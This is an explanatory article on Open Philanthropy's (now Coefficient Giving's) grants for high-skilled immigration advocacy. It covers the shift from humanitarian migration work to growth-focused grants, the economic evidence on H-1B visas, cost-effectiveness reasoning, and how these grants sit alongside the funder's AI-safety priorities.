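# Open Philanthropy's funding of high-skilled immigration advocacy

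## What has Open Philanthropy funded, and how did it come to high-skilled immigration?

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker based in San Francisco, changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Since 2021 it has funded think tanks, university researchers and a regranting fund to work on high-skilled immigration, the migration of people with advanced education or rare expertise, such as researchers, engineers and founders. Some grants pay for research and advocacy to change US immigration law, and others help people use existing visas. These grants are a small part of its giving, and they followed earlier immigration work that was mainly about poor people in poor countries.

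### The funder and its money

The organization began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Good Ventures never built up a foundation staff. Tuna said in a conversation published by Stanford PACS (2026), a research center on philanthropy, that the couple instead worked with GiveWell to create a separate project, whose research they always intended to be available to other donors. Good Ventures usually paid for the grants, which is why the grant notices often describe them as "recommended" by Open Philanthropy.

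Between 2014 and November 2025, the organization directed more than $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving's (2025) press release on its name change. Its chief executive, Berger (2026), wrote in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed over $1 billion in 2025 alone, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. Tuna and Moskovitz therefore still supply roughly four-fifths of the money. The name change is part of an attempt to lower that share by turning the old grant programs into funds that any large donor can join.

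Good Ventures and its adviser have close ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good with given resources. The trade publication *Philanthropy News Digest* described the connection in those terms in a passage included in Good Ventures' *Recent press about our work*. The influence is easiest to see in how the organization picks causes. Coefficient Giving (2025) listed three criteria: how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how much philanthropic money it already attracts, and how far more money could help. Immigration has always done well on the first criterion, but the third, which the funder calls tractability, has been a problem from the start.

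### The visas

The H-1B is the main US temporary work visa for jobs that normally need a degree. Congress sets an annual cap that applies to most employers, and the government has used a lottery when applications exceeded it. The O-1 is for people of extraordinary ability, and the J-1 is for exchange visitors, including researchers. Foreign students can work in the country after their degree under Optional Practical Training (OPT), and science and engineering graduates can extend that permission through STEM OPT. A funder that wants a higher H-1B cap has to persuade Congress, but it can start with employers, universities and applicants if it wants more people to use the O-1 or J-1.

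### Labor mobility and the gain to migrants

Open Philanthropy's interest in immigration goes back to *Labor Mobility*, a 2013 report that it called a "shallow investigation", its term for a brief look at an area before deciding whether to study it further. Staff took up the subject after coming across papers in which economists estimated that loosening or removing barriers to migration could raise world output by about 50%. Another reason was that the development scholar Lant Pritchett had told staff of GiveWell and Good Ventures in June 2012 that freer labor mobility was one of three philanthropic causes with potentially extremely high returns.

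The argument rested on how much a person's income depends on where they live. Most poor people live in poor countries, and by one estimate Open Philanthropy cited, differences between countries' average incomes make up 85% of global income inequality. Moving from a poor country to a rich one can thus raise a person's income several times over without any change in their skills. Gallup polling suggested that about 630 million adults would move to another country if they could.

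The report relied on three studies of visa lotteries for direct evidence. Because a lottery selects applicants at random, winners and losers are alike on average before the draw, so researchers can attribute later differences between them to migration. Tongans who won the right to settle in New Zealand had four times the household income after four years and three times the spending, though the effects on happiness and mental health were mixed. The second study followed only the relatives whom Samoan migrants to New Zealand left behind. These relatives seemed to gain, but the result depended on the statistical method. The third study covered employees of one Indian technology firm. Those who won an H-1B visa and moved to the United States earned about $55,000 a year more at market exchange rates, and their real wages more than doubled.

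The Indian study is the only one of the three about high-skilled workers, and like the others, it measures what the migrants themselves earned. In 2013, Open Philanthropy did not consider whether those engineers made anyone else more productive. It noted that all three studies were too small to show whether migration raises or lowers wages generally in the sending or the receiving country. It also listed objections it had seen but not fully investigated: lower pay for less-educated workers in the destination country, the loss of doctors and nurses from poor countries, and the possibility that migrants end up less happy.

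Open Philanthropy acknowledged in the report that public opinion in rich countries was generally strongly against more immigration, and that it had no sense of whether a philanthropist could change a wealthy government's policy or what trying would cost. Other funders, including the Ford, Carnegie and MacArthur foundations, had done some work on immigration. But Open Philanthropy thought the field neglected people who had not yet migrated, since they have no vote and no lobby in the countries they would like to enter.

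This led to a grant program with an openly humanitarian purpose. Open Philanthropy's public page for the program, *Immigration Policy*, referred to "substantial humanitarian benefits to reducing barriers to immigration" and to moving people "particularly from lower-income to higher-income countries". The page's tally reached 25 grants totaling more than $15 million.

The longest-running grantee was the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank where the economist Michael Clemens led a team on migration. Open Philanthropy first supported the team in 2014, at roughly $400,000 a year, and renewed the grant in 2017 with $1.8 million over three years. It credited Clemens and Pritchett with bringing the subject to its attention. In its write-up of the renewal, Open Philanthropy's best guess was that the team's work had "not yet caused material policy changes", which it considered normal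 for a think tank over three years. It thought the strongest argument against the grant was that Clemens's proposals had very little political or public support and that nobody had a particular plan for building any. It would count the grant a success if Clemens's coming book was extremely well received, if one of the team's initiatives looked like a good return on the money, or if the team's plans became ambitious enough to justify a large increase. It put the chance of at least one of these at about 50%.

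Open Philanthropy also paid for a project to bring Haitian farmers to the United States for seasonal work, on a visa that had room for more workers. It supported the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank that argues for more immigration, and helped start Labor Mobility Partnerships, which promotes legal routes for workers to move between countries. In 2016 Open Philanthropy began funding work on refugees, giving $700,000 over two years to the International Refugee Assistance Project. It had assumed that other foundations already covered refugee resettlement, as it explained in *International Refugee Assistance Project — General Support (2016)*, but changed its mind partly because it learned how little foundation money went to advocacy in that area.

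### The retreat around 2020

The terms of Open Philanthropy's 2020 immigration grants suggest that it was withdrawing, although the year looks like a high point in dollars. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Immigration Policy"* lists four grants from that year, worth $3.5 million together, but grants that run for several years tend to come up for renewal at the same time. The Center for Global Development received $1 million over three years, with one year at the old rate and two at a lower level that Open Philanthropy thought "more sustainable for the long run", according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for Global Development — Migration Program (2020)*, an entry in an online database. Its funding therefore fell from about $600,000 a year to about $200,000. The Niskanen Center got an exit grant, a last payment that gives a recipient time to find other funders. So did Labor Mobility Partnerships,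 although Open Philanthropy had reportedly never planned to support it for long. Another $1 million went to the charity Mercy Corps for a pilot and trial of seasonal migration, which was more a test of a program than an attempt to change policy.

The refugee work lasted a little longer. Open Philanthropy gave the International Refugee Assistance Project a final $1 million in July 2022, to cover about two years of operations.

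Open Philanthropy announced no change of strategy at the time, so outsiders have had to infer the reason from the grants. The most plausible reason, though not one the funder has given, is that policy proved hard to change. Nothing in the record suggests that the funder had come to doubt the gains to migrants. Its doubts in 2013 and again in 2017 were about politics, and it had little reason to drop them. Congress failed to pass an immigration reform in 2013, and the first Trump administration cut refugee admissions and took Haiti off the list of countries eligible for seasonal work visas. The funder had also raised its cost-effectiveness bar, the minimum good per dollar that it expects of a grant, in 2019, which made it harder for a cause with a large but improbable payoff to qualify.

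### From humanitarian gains to growth

In July 2021, as its older program shrank, Open Philanthropy gave $600,000 over two years to the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington science policy non-profit, for "work on high-skilled immigration policy". Two Open Philanthropy staff members investigated the grant, including Alexander Berger, now the chief executive. Three months later, Open Philanthropy provided $2,215,000 for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a new Washington think tank that works on immigration, science policy and technology.

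Open Philanthropy made the grant to the scientists' federation under immigration policy, before it had a separate program for innovation. It launched that program, Innovation Policy, in November 2022 under Matt Clancy, an economist who had previously worked at IFP, according to Coefficient Giving's *Matt Clancy*. The program's stated aim was to "accelerate scientific and technological progress to make life better for billions of people", and its listed interests included helping people, "especially highly skilled individuals", move to countries at the scientific and technological frontier.

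Both programs ultimately aim to improve human welfare, but they focus on benefits to different people. In the older program, the main beneficiary is the migrant, and the case is stronger the poorer the migrant's home country is. In the newer one, most of the benefit is a spillover, meaning that it goes to people other than those who produce or pay for it. For example, a migrant may help develop a vaccine or a chip that benefits people who have never met them. A German physicist's move from Munich to Boston may therefore matter a great deal under the newer program's reasoning, though it adds little under the older one's. The opposite is true for a Haitian farm worker. An Indian engineer with an H-1B visa matters under both, so the evidence from 2013 remained relevant when the reasons changed.

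Good Ventures also continued to fund work on the older concern. Between October 2021 and November 2022 it paid for research on rural-to-urban migration in Kenya ($1,074,377), a trial of seasonal migration in Niger ($650,000) and Clemens's research at George Mason University, where he had moved ($450,000). All of this money was for research, while the money for changing American immigration policy now went to high-skilled immigration.

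### The grants since 2021

Open Philanthropy's dedicated grants funded research and advocacy by the Economic Innovation Group, another Washington think tank, with the stated goal of reforms that would increase high-skilled immigration to the United States. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group that estimates how proposed policies would affect the federal budget and the economy, received a gift to model the budget effects of high-skilled immigration, according to Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — High-Skilled Immigration Budget Modeling*. Longterm Wiki's *Federation of American Scientists — High-Skilled Immigration Reform* (2026) lists a second grant to the Federation of American Scientists.

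The Fund for Global Talent Mobility has received more dedicated money than any other recipient. Unlike the think tanks, it passes Open Philanthropy's money on in smaller grants. Amy Nice, an immigration lawyer, directs the fund and handles applications on what Open Philanthropy called "an expedited timeline". Good Ventures' *Fund for Global Talent Mobility — High-Skilled Immigration Grants (2024)* describes how the fund's grantees try to increase the use of existing routes such as the O-1 and J-1 visas. This work doesn't require a vote in Congress, an obstacle that Open Philanthropy had worried about since 2013. The earlier project for Haitian farmers also relied on a visa that the law already provided.

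| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Federation of American Scientists | $600,000 | Work on high-skilled immigration policy, over two years |
| February 2023 | Federation of American Scientists | $352,150 | High-skilled immigration reform |
| April 2023 | Economic Innovation Group | $1,223,935 | Research and advocacy for reforms, over two years |
| October 2023 | Fund for Global Talent Mobility | $900,000 | Regranting to increase use of existing visas |
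| April 2024 | Penn Wharton Budget Model | $1,100,000 | Budget modeling, over two years |
| June 2024 | University of Warwick | $210,000 | Research on high-skilled immigration |
| November 2024 | Fund for Global Talent Mobility | $1,100,000 | Regranting, including for O-1 and J-1 use |
| June 2025 | Fund for Global Talent Mobility | $777,700 | Further support for the fund |
| **Total** | | **$6,263,785** | |

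The total is about $6.05 million without the Warwick grant, which pays for academic research, though Good Ventures still files it under immigration policy. Three grants to the Fund for Global Talent Mobility account for $2.78 million, so nearly half of the dedicated money has gone to helping people use the present system. The latest known grant is from June 2025. When Coefficient Giving announced its new name in November 2025, it also mentioned a contribution to Renaissance Philanthropy's Talent Mobility Fund, which has nearly the same name and the same aim as the Fund for Global Talent Mobility, but it gave no amount or date.

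Open Philanthropy published much less about these grants than about the earlier ones. For its 2017 grant to the Center for Global Development, it published its reasons, its reservations, a forecast and questions to check later. For its grant to the Economic Innovation Group, it published only two sentences, which gave the amount, the purpose and the program the grant belonged to. It did not say what result it expected, how likely it thought that result was, or what would have led it to stop funding.

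### Why the Institute for Progress does not fit the total

IFP has received far more than any recipient in the table. The first grant, of $2,215,000 over a year and a half, was for research and advocacy on policies relevant to several of the funder's areas, "including immigration policy and scientific research", according to Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress — Policy Research*. In 2023, Open Philanthropy added three grants totaling $9,341,660 over three years for general support, which IFP may spend on any of its work. That work includes immigration and metascience, the study of how science works and how best to fund it.

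The two sums come to about $11.56 million. Some of that paid for immigration work, since IFP is one of the most active groups in the field, but IFP also publishes papers on research funding. The true figure for high-skilled immigration since 2021 therefore lies between $6.3 million, which excludes all of IFP's money, and $17.8 million, which includes all of it. If a third of IFP's money went to immigration, for example, the total would be about $10.1 million, but neither organization has published the actual share.

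The lower figure is also inexact, because a think tank with a grant for one subject can move its other money to other subjects. Open Philanthropy recognized this in 2017, when its staff thought it likely that the Center for Global Development would have paid for part of Clemens's program anyway. The table also omits grants to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy supported as part of its own work on AI.

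Even the upper figure is less than 0.5% of the $4 billion that the organization had directed by late 2025. Immigration is a larger share of its funding within the smaller field of innovation policy. *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund* (Berger and Reid, 2025) reports that Open Philanthropy made over $20 million in grants to speed up scientific and technological progress between 2021 and March 2025. Grants to IFP alone equal about half of that amount.

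### The Abundance and Growth Fund

The fund that Berger and Reid announced in March 2025 took over both Innovation Policy and Open Philanthropy's older work on housing. It is to spend at least $120 million over three years. Good Ventures committed $60 million, and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and other private donors supplied the rest. Berger and Reid said the fund aims to "accelerate economic growth", speed up advances in science and technology, and make housing and other necessities cheaper. They blamed regulation and rigid institutions for artificial scarcity, and named housing, energy permits, clinical trials, non-compete agreements and occupational licensing as areas in which to remove constraints.

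That list does not include immigration, although a cap on visas is a similar constraint. The fund's 2026 page also omits it, listing housing, innovation policy, energy, clinical trials, state capacity and the movements that promote abundance and progress. Yet the same fund, run by Coefficient Giving, made the June 2025 grant to the Fund for Global Talent Mobility. The simplest reading is that high-skilled immigration continues as an unlisted part of innovation policy, whose earlier page did name it. The funder has not explained the omission. About half of the fund's money comes from donors other than Good Ventures, so not every new grant can still be treated as Tuna and Moskovitz's money.

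Open Philanthropy did mention high-skilled immigration when it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving. It counted, among the people whom markets and governments neglect, the millions who "would like to move to regions where they could innovate faster" but have no say over high-skill immigration or housing supply. This combines its 2013 concern for would-be migrants who have no vote with its later interest in what they might invent.

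In July 2026 the organization hired Caleb Watney, a co-founder of IFP who had managed its work on metascience, high-skilled immigration and AI. According to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), he now oversees the Abundance and Growth Fund, along with the funder's US AI policy work and government relations. Clancy, his former colleague at IFP, still runs the fund.

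## Does the economic case support these grants?

The case for the newer grants depends on four claims. Many people can use an idea at the same time, so new ideas drive long-run growth. Skilled migrants produce more or better ideas when they work where research is strongest. Visa rules keep some of them out of those places. And advocates can change the rules, or help more people use the existing ones, for much less than the gain is worth.

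Open Philanthropy has explained its claim about growth in the most detail. Berger and Reid gave penicillin and jet engines as examples of ideas that many people can apply at once. They cited the Stanford economist Chad Jones, who estimated that growth in ideas accounts for around 50% of the growth in US GDP per person over the past half-century. They also cited Ben Jones and Larry Summers, who estimated the social return on $1 of research and development (R&D) at $14.40. Berger and Reid said that calculations by Open Philanthropy's staff, which include benefits to other countries, produced a higher figure.

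Two of Berger and Reid's colleagues applied this argument to immigration, though Berger and Reid themselves did not. Davidson (2022), in *Social Returns to Productivity Growth*, wrote that lobbying for more high-skilled visas could speed up research more than funding research directly, because it could increase the effective number of skilled researchers in the world. Matt Clancy said on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours that changes to high-skilled immigration law would make science more effective "across the board". But when Open Philanthropy first supported the Niskanen Center's immigration work in 2015, it said it had no strong sense of whether the center's approach would succeed.

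### The bar, and why ordinary research does not meet it

The funder compares grants in a common unit. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* defines one unit as the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The funder assumes that a 1% rise in income is equally valuable to everyone, so a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone who earns $500 a year. A year of healthy life counts as 100,000 units. Staff divide a grant's expected benefit in these units by its cost in dollars, and the result has to reach the cost-effectiveness bar. A 10% chance of a 30,000x return counts the same as a guaranteed 3,000x return. Staff may skip the full calculation for grants that are very small or hard to model.

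Open Philanthropy's original bar was 100x, about the value of giving cash to very poor people. In 2019 it reviewed 33 of its past estimates and found that all passed 100x but only 8 passed 1,000x, so it made 1,000x its tentative bar for new programs. The bar rose to roughly 2,100x in 2023 and fell to about 2,000x in December 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025). In July 2026 the funder cut it to about 1,000x, mainly because it expected much more money from Good Ventures and other donors, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). The immigration grants of 2024 and 2025 therefore faced a bar about twice as high as today's.

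Davidson estimated the value of R&D on this scale, starting with a simple case in which a donor adds $20 billion to the roughly $2 trillion that the world spends on R&D each year. The extra 1% of spending raises that year's productivity growth from 1% to 1.01%, which leaves everyone's income 0.01% higher afterward. Over 50 years, with 8 billion people, this is worth as much as raising the incomes of 400 million people by 10% for one year. Giving the $20 billion as cash to people who earn $500 a year would do equally well, since it would pay for 400 million gifts of $50. In this simple case, R&D therefore scores 100x, the same as cash for the very poor.

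He then made the case more realistic by crediting R&D with only 40% of productivity growth and assuming that the world as a whole gets 70% of the gains made at the frontier. He multiplied the result by 1.5 because a more productive economy also invests in more machinery. His other changes, such as accounting for new ideas getting harder to find and counting benefits for much longer than 50 years, roughly cancelled out. His final figure was 45x. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, included gains in health and estimated about 70x for the average dollar spent on science.

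Later research gives some support to the idea that the gains spread widely. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, by De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, estimates that the world's return on US public non-defense R&D is about twice the American return. The foreign gains were mostly outside the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, so Davidson's 70% may be too cautious.

Even so, 45x and 70x are far below the 1,000x bar. To meet it, an immigration grant has to do 14 to 22 times as much good as spending the same money on ordinary research. Davidson thought advocacy for high-skilled immigration would probably meet it, but his published model covers only direct spending on R&D. Clancy gave 80,000 Hours an example of how it might work, with numbers he said he was making up. If $1 billion a year made the $360 billion that the world spends on science 10% more effective, that would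 be like adding $36 billion of science spending. At $70 of benefit per dollar, the gain would be worth about $2.5 trillion, but this return comes almost entirely from the assumed 10%.

Davidson also warned that he had left out possible harms from research, which could reverse his conclusion. Clancy examined one of them, the danger that faster progress in biology would let terrorists engineer deadly viruses sooner. He found that science remains worth speeding up unless such dangers add more than about 0.15% a year to mortality, and the forecasts he considered best were well below that. The result is much less certain if a catastrophe could end civilization. Specialists in a 2022 forecasting tournament put the annual risk of extinction about 140 times higher than generalists with good forecasting records did. Clancy leaned toward the generalists, with about 75% confidence. These dangers matter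 for immigration because a visa rule can't select only the people who will do safe research.

### Do skilled migrants produce more ideas?

The best recent evidence on H-1B visas comes from a temporary rise in the cap. Congress raised the cap from 65,000 to 115,000 for 1999 and 2000 and to 195,000 for the next three years, then let it fall back in 2004. *Long-Run Effects of H-1B Immigration on the U.S. Economy* (Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues, 2026) compared industries that relied on H-1B workers with others that had similar shares of graduates and similar income growth before 2000. Congress raised the cap during the technology boom, so without this matching, gains from the boom would have looked like effects of the visas.

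They found that most of the benefit went to people who worked alongside the engineers. US-born graduates in non-STEM jobs (those outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics) earned about 1.2% more in the long run for each H-1B worker that the higher cap added per 100 existing workers. In computer systems design, the industry most affected, the gain came to about 15%. Industries that bought from the affected ones also gained, but those that supplied the affected ones showed no clear change. The economists read this as a sign of higher productivity, since cheaper labor alone should have affected suppliers too.

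Abramitzky and colleagues found no increase in patents. Earlier work by Kerr and Lincoln had linked H-1B workers to more patenting, but Abramitzky's team found that the extra patents in those regions came mostly from industries that hire few H-1B workers. In a December 2026 article for the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, the team attributed the gains to better implementation rather than invention.

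These results support only part of the funder's argument. The visas benefited people other than the migrants, but the measured benefit was higher pay in American industries, while the funder's argument is about ideas that people everywhere can reuse. Patents are an imperfect measure of such ideas, because many software improvements are never patented and the data cover only publicly traded companies. The matching method also has limits. In a test, it removed more than half of the bias with six or more earlier periods of data, but only 12% with two. The main income results rely on three censuses.

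Studies of the H-1B lottery are less favorable. Doran, Gelber and Isen compared firms that won visas in the lotteries for fiscal years 2006 and 2007 with firms that lost. Winning one more visa led a firm to employ about 1.5 fewer other workers and had at most a modest effect on its patenting. They concluded that other differences between firms explain why those with H-1B workers grow faster and innovate more.

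A lottery gives cleaner evidence about a single firm, but it misses benefits to competitors or customers, and workers whom one firm doesn't hire may find jobs at another. This may explain why the cap study found gains where Doran and colleagues found few. Lottery results also vary. Abramitzky and colleagues cite a later lottery study in which most existing employees of winning firms got raises of 3–5%, while long-serving US-born graduates lost out. But Doran and colleagues and the cap study both found that H-1B workers at private firms made little difference to patenting.

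Neither study covers scientists at universities and non-profit research institutes, whose employers are exempt from the cap. These scientists are closer to the people the funder's argument is about, and some of its grants promote the O-1 and J-1 visas that many of them use. Abramitzky and colleagues cite research showing that Jewish scientists who fled Germany increased American invention, but also that Soviet mathematicians who arrived after 1992 pushed US-born mathematicians out of top positions. If the number of university posts is fixed, a newcomer adds only the difference between their work and that of the person they displace.

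The Economic Innovation Group, one of the funder's grantees, argues for much larger effects. In its podcast *High-skilled Immigration* (2025), staff said that immigrants are 80% more likely than US-born people to start a business, and that immigrants founded 55% of American startups worth at least $1 billion. They also cited estimates that immigrants produced about 30% of the value of recent US innovation. These figures measure what immigrants have contributed, but not how much less they would have contributed elsewhere. A funder that counts benefits to everyone should credit the move only with that difference.

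There is better evidence that visa rules keep people out. Mayda and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of the H-1B Quota*, found that for-profit firms hired significantly fewer new H-1B workers after the cap fell in 2004 than they otherwise would have, and did not make up for it by hiring more Americans with similar skills.

### Wages, outsourcing and the countries migrants leave

Years before its newer grants, Open Philanthropy commissioned David Roodman to review research on how immigration affects wages. *David Roodman's Draft Writeup on Immigration and Current Residents' Wages* (Karnofsky, 2014) summarizes the review, which staff had not yet fully checked. Most studies in the review found that a 10-percentage-point rise in immigrants' share of the labor force changes native-born workers' earnings by between −2% and +2%. Roodman considered many of the studies unreliable but saw little evidence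 of large losses. Recent low-skilled migrants were the people most at risk from new low-skilled migrants, and he suggested that admitting more skilled workers at the same time would lessen the effect on the earlier migrants.

American engineers have the most reason to worry about the H-1B. Abramitzky and colleagues found a small loss for US-born graduates in STEM jobs, but wrote in *Freedom Frequency* that it faded within a decade. Over that decade, college-educated colleagues in other jobs had percentage gains about five times as large as the loss. The Economic Innovation Group argues that the pay gap between graduates and other workers should also narrow, because graduates face more competition while demand for other workers' labor rises.

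Another objection is that outsourcing companies use the H-1B to bring in cheaper staff for routine computing work, so the visas don't go to unusually talented people. In *Revised Version of H-1B Wage Gap Paper Available*, Borjas estimated in 2026 that H-1B workers earn 15.5% less than comparable Americans. Borjas acknowledged two written critiques, one by He and Ozimek and one by Clemens. Both critiques have links to Open Philanthropy, since Ozimek is chief economist at the Economic Innovation Group and Open Philanthropy supported Clemens's research for years.

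The way the government awards the visas may make this problem worse. Hegarty and Mehra (2026) note that a pure lottery can attract excess or low-quality applications, and they model a system that favors higher wages instead. Staff at the Economic Innovation Group also dislike the lottery and want to change which workers get visas. The objection therefore applies most strongly to raising the cap alone, and less to changing how the government selects workers or helping people apply for the more selective O-1.

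Supporters of more visas reply that restrictions can send work abroad instead of to Americans, an effect Britta Glennon has studied. This weakens the case for cuts, but it also lowers the value of each visa. If the United States turns away an engineer who then does the same job for the same company in Vancouver, the world loses only whatever extra the engineer would have achieved in California.

Migrants' home countries may lose teachers, founders and taxpayers as well as researchers. But the chance to emigrate may encourage more people to study, and not all of them leave. *From Asia with Skills* describes how India's engineering schools and the Philippines' nursing schools helped meet American demand, though growth in such schools does not prove that a country gains overall. Any estimate of a migrant's benefit to others should subtract what their home country loses.

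### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from the funder. Suppose that it gives $1 million for advocacy. To reach 1,000x, the grant has to produce $1 billion of benefits, measured in the funder's unit. If each additional migrant brings $1 million in spillovers, the grant must lead to 1,000 additional migrants on average. It could do this by raising the chance of a reform that admits 50,000 people by 2 percentage points, because 2% of 50,000 is 1,000. The general formula is:

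multiple = (rise in chance of reform × additional migrants × spillover per migrant) ÷ cost of grant

| Spillover per migrant | Additional migrants needed at 1,000x | Rise in chance of reform needed at 1,000x | Rise needed at 2,000x |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 4,000 | 8 points | 16 points |
| $1 million | 1,000 | 2 points | 4 points |
| $5 million | 200 | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |

The grant's effect on the chance of reform matters just as much. If the grant raises that chance by only 0.1 percentage points, it leads to 50 additional migrants on average, and each must bring $20 million in spillovers to justify the grant. If it raises the chance by 5 percentage points, $400,000 each is enough.

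A spillover of $1 million is plausible for a typical H-1B worker, though far from certain. The Economic Innovation Group estimates that such a worker pays about $40,000 a year more in federal taxes than they use in federal services, or $1 million over 25 years if they stay. However, the funder values benefits to well-paid Americans at less than their dollar amount, counting an extra dollar for someone who earns $100,000 as only half a unit. Ideas that raise incomes in poor countries count for much more, but the H-1B studies did not measure those benefits.

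The example also leaves out the migrants' own gains, which were the main reason for the funder's earlier immigration grants. Doubling someone's income is worth about 35,000 units a year (50,000 times the natural logarithm of 2), or roughly 1 million units over 30 years. The Indian H-1B lottery winners gained more than this. If a gain of 1 million units is added to a $1 million spillover, the grant would need only about 500 additional migrants, or a 1-percentage-point rise in the chance of reform.

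The chance of success is harder to estimate, and Coefficient Giving may be too optimistic about it. In 2025, its staff and GiveWell's staff each assessed a sample of Coefficient Giving's grants, and Coefficient Giving's estimates were roughly three times as high as GiveWell's. Coefficient Giving said that GiveWell might be more skeptical of its assumptions about how often policy grants succeed and how long their effects last. If GiveWell is right, a grant that Coefficient Giving scores at 1,000x is worth about 330x.

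Grants that promote existing visas don't depend on reform, so their value depends only on how many additional migrants they bring in. At $1 million in spillovers per person, the $1.1 million that Open Philanthropy (2024) gave to the Fund for Global Talent Mobility would need to bring in 1,100 additional migrants to reach today's bar, or about 2,300 to reach the bar when the grant was made. People who would have come anyway on another visa don't count, though someone who takes an O-1 instead of an H-1B may free a place under the cap for another worker.

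## How do the grants fit with Open Philanthropy's AI strategy?

Some of the skilled migrants these grants help will work on AI. Open Philanthropy has spent far more on reducing the dangers of AI than on immigration, and it has publicly doubted whether faster AI development would be good for the world. But several of its grantees argue that the United States needs more immigrants to stay ahead of China in AI.

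### The funder's stated reasons

Open Philanthropy listed its grants to the Economic Innovation Group, the Fund for Global Talent Mobility and the Federation of American Scientists under innovation or immigration policy, and mentioned neither AI nor competition with China in the grant notices. Berger and Reid didn't mention competition with China when they announced the Abundance and Growth Fund. *28 Thoughts on Abundance and Growth*, the fund's list of the ideas behind its work, doesn't mention a race with China either.

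Open Philanthropy said that its Innovation Policy program sought growth "without unduly increasing risks from emerging technologies", but it didn't explain how this limit applied to visas.

A separate program deals with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* lists the work this program supports as technical safety research, AI policy work, training for people in both fields, and projects that would matter most if transformative AI arrives soon, and the list does not include immigration.

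Open Philanthropy's *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety* acknowledges "tensions to navigate" between the two aims but describes safety as "a precondition for ongoing innovation". The funder bases its giving on several worldviews, so it can support growth and AI safety without deriving both from one strategy. Supporting both does not settle whether the United States should admit more AI researchers. Caleb Watney's appointment has brought the growth work and US AI policy under one manager.

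### CSET's research on AI workers

The AI program did pay for research on immigration, through Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened in 2019 to advise policymakers on technology and security. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to launch the center and later added $42 million. According to CSET, this brought its funding from all donors to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. Open Philanthropy's $97 million is about 15 times what it has spent specifically on high-skilled immigration since 2021, though immigration was only one of many subjects that CSET studied.

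CSET surveyed recent graduates of leading American PhD programs in AI and received 254 responses, a response rate of about 11%. Of the non-citizens working in the United States, 60% reported significant difficulties with the immigration system, and 77% of those said the difficulties made them more likely to leave. But among graduates who had left, only 33% said the immigration system was extremely relevant to their decision, compared with 60% for jobs abroad and 57% for family obligations. Easier visas would therefore probably keep some AI researchers in the country, but fewer than one would expect from the complaints.

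A funder can support research on the AI workforce without wanting more AI researchers to immigrate. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grant, wrote in a 2020 post for Open Philanthropy that studies of the AI workforce were among the work that had probably made a good outcome from transformative AI more likely. He valued them for their information about a factor important to AI strategy.

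### The grantees' case for more AI immigration

The Institute for Progress (IFP) makes the most detailed argument in *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (2025), which begins with the claim that "International talent is necessary for US AI dominance." It relies heavily on CSET's research. Immigrants had founded or co-founded 66% of the 50 American AI startups that *Forbes* considered most promising in 2019, and 72% of those immigrant founders had first come on student visas. Foreign-born students earn most American PhDs in computer science. Between 2015 and 2019, employment of computer research scientists rose by 73% and their average pay by 27%, about four times the national rate of pay growth. IFP treats this as evidence of a lasting shortage.

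IFP argues that long waits for green cards waste some of this talent even when people stay. Because universities are exempt from the H-1B cap, some researchers remain in academic jobs when they would rather join or start a company. Meanwhile, Canada, the United Kingdom and China are recruiting the same people.

Most of IFP's 11 recommendations are changes that the executive branch could make without Congress:

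- Add AI occupations to Schedule A, a list of jobs with a recognized shortage of American workers, for which employers face less paperwork when they sponsor a green card. The government has not updated the list since the 1990s.
- Reissue more than 300,000 green cards that Congress authorized but the government never used.
- Let people renew work visas inside the United States, so that a trip abroad doesn't interrupt their research for months.
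- Change the rules for the O-1A, the branch of the O-1 that covers science and business, so that consulates stop rejecting founders who can't prove that they plan to leave again.
- Start a "Project Paperclip 2.0", named after the program that recruited German scientists after the Second World War. The Defense Department would look for leading AI researchers abroad, possibly including staff at Chinese AI labs.

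The Federation of American Scientists also cites competition with China. It wants Congress to create a "National Security Startup Visa" for founders of AI companies who have raised money from American investors and will hire at least five Americans in their first year.

Sources other than the funder's grantees also support the argument. In *Trump’s Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, Kraus (2025) reported an estimate that 72% of elite AI researchers earned their first degree outside the United States. Kraus also noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek built a strong model with relatively modest computing power, arguably because its staff were unusually able. If a few such people make that much difference, the country where they work matters a great deal.

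These figures, like the Economic Innovation Group's on startups, don't show how much less the same people would have achieved elsewhere. IFP also assumes that American dominance is desirable, while Open Philanthropy has been more cautious.

### The funder's doubts about speed and superiority

When it announced the CSET grant, Open Philanthropy said that national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, which does not prevent accidents. It also worried about arms races and about crises in which a country strikes first because it fears losing its weapons. In its view, "the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority could make such risks much worse". Open Philanthropy was objecting to the pursuit of superiority at the expense of everything else, so it could still think an American lead has some value.

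Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy often could not tell whether achieving a particular AI policy goal would be good or bad in the long run, a more basic problem that he called sign uncertainty. One of his examples was faster AI development, which might make politics more cooperative by raising economic growth but might also leave less time to develop and test safeguards.

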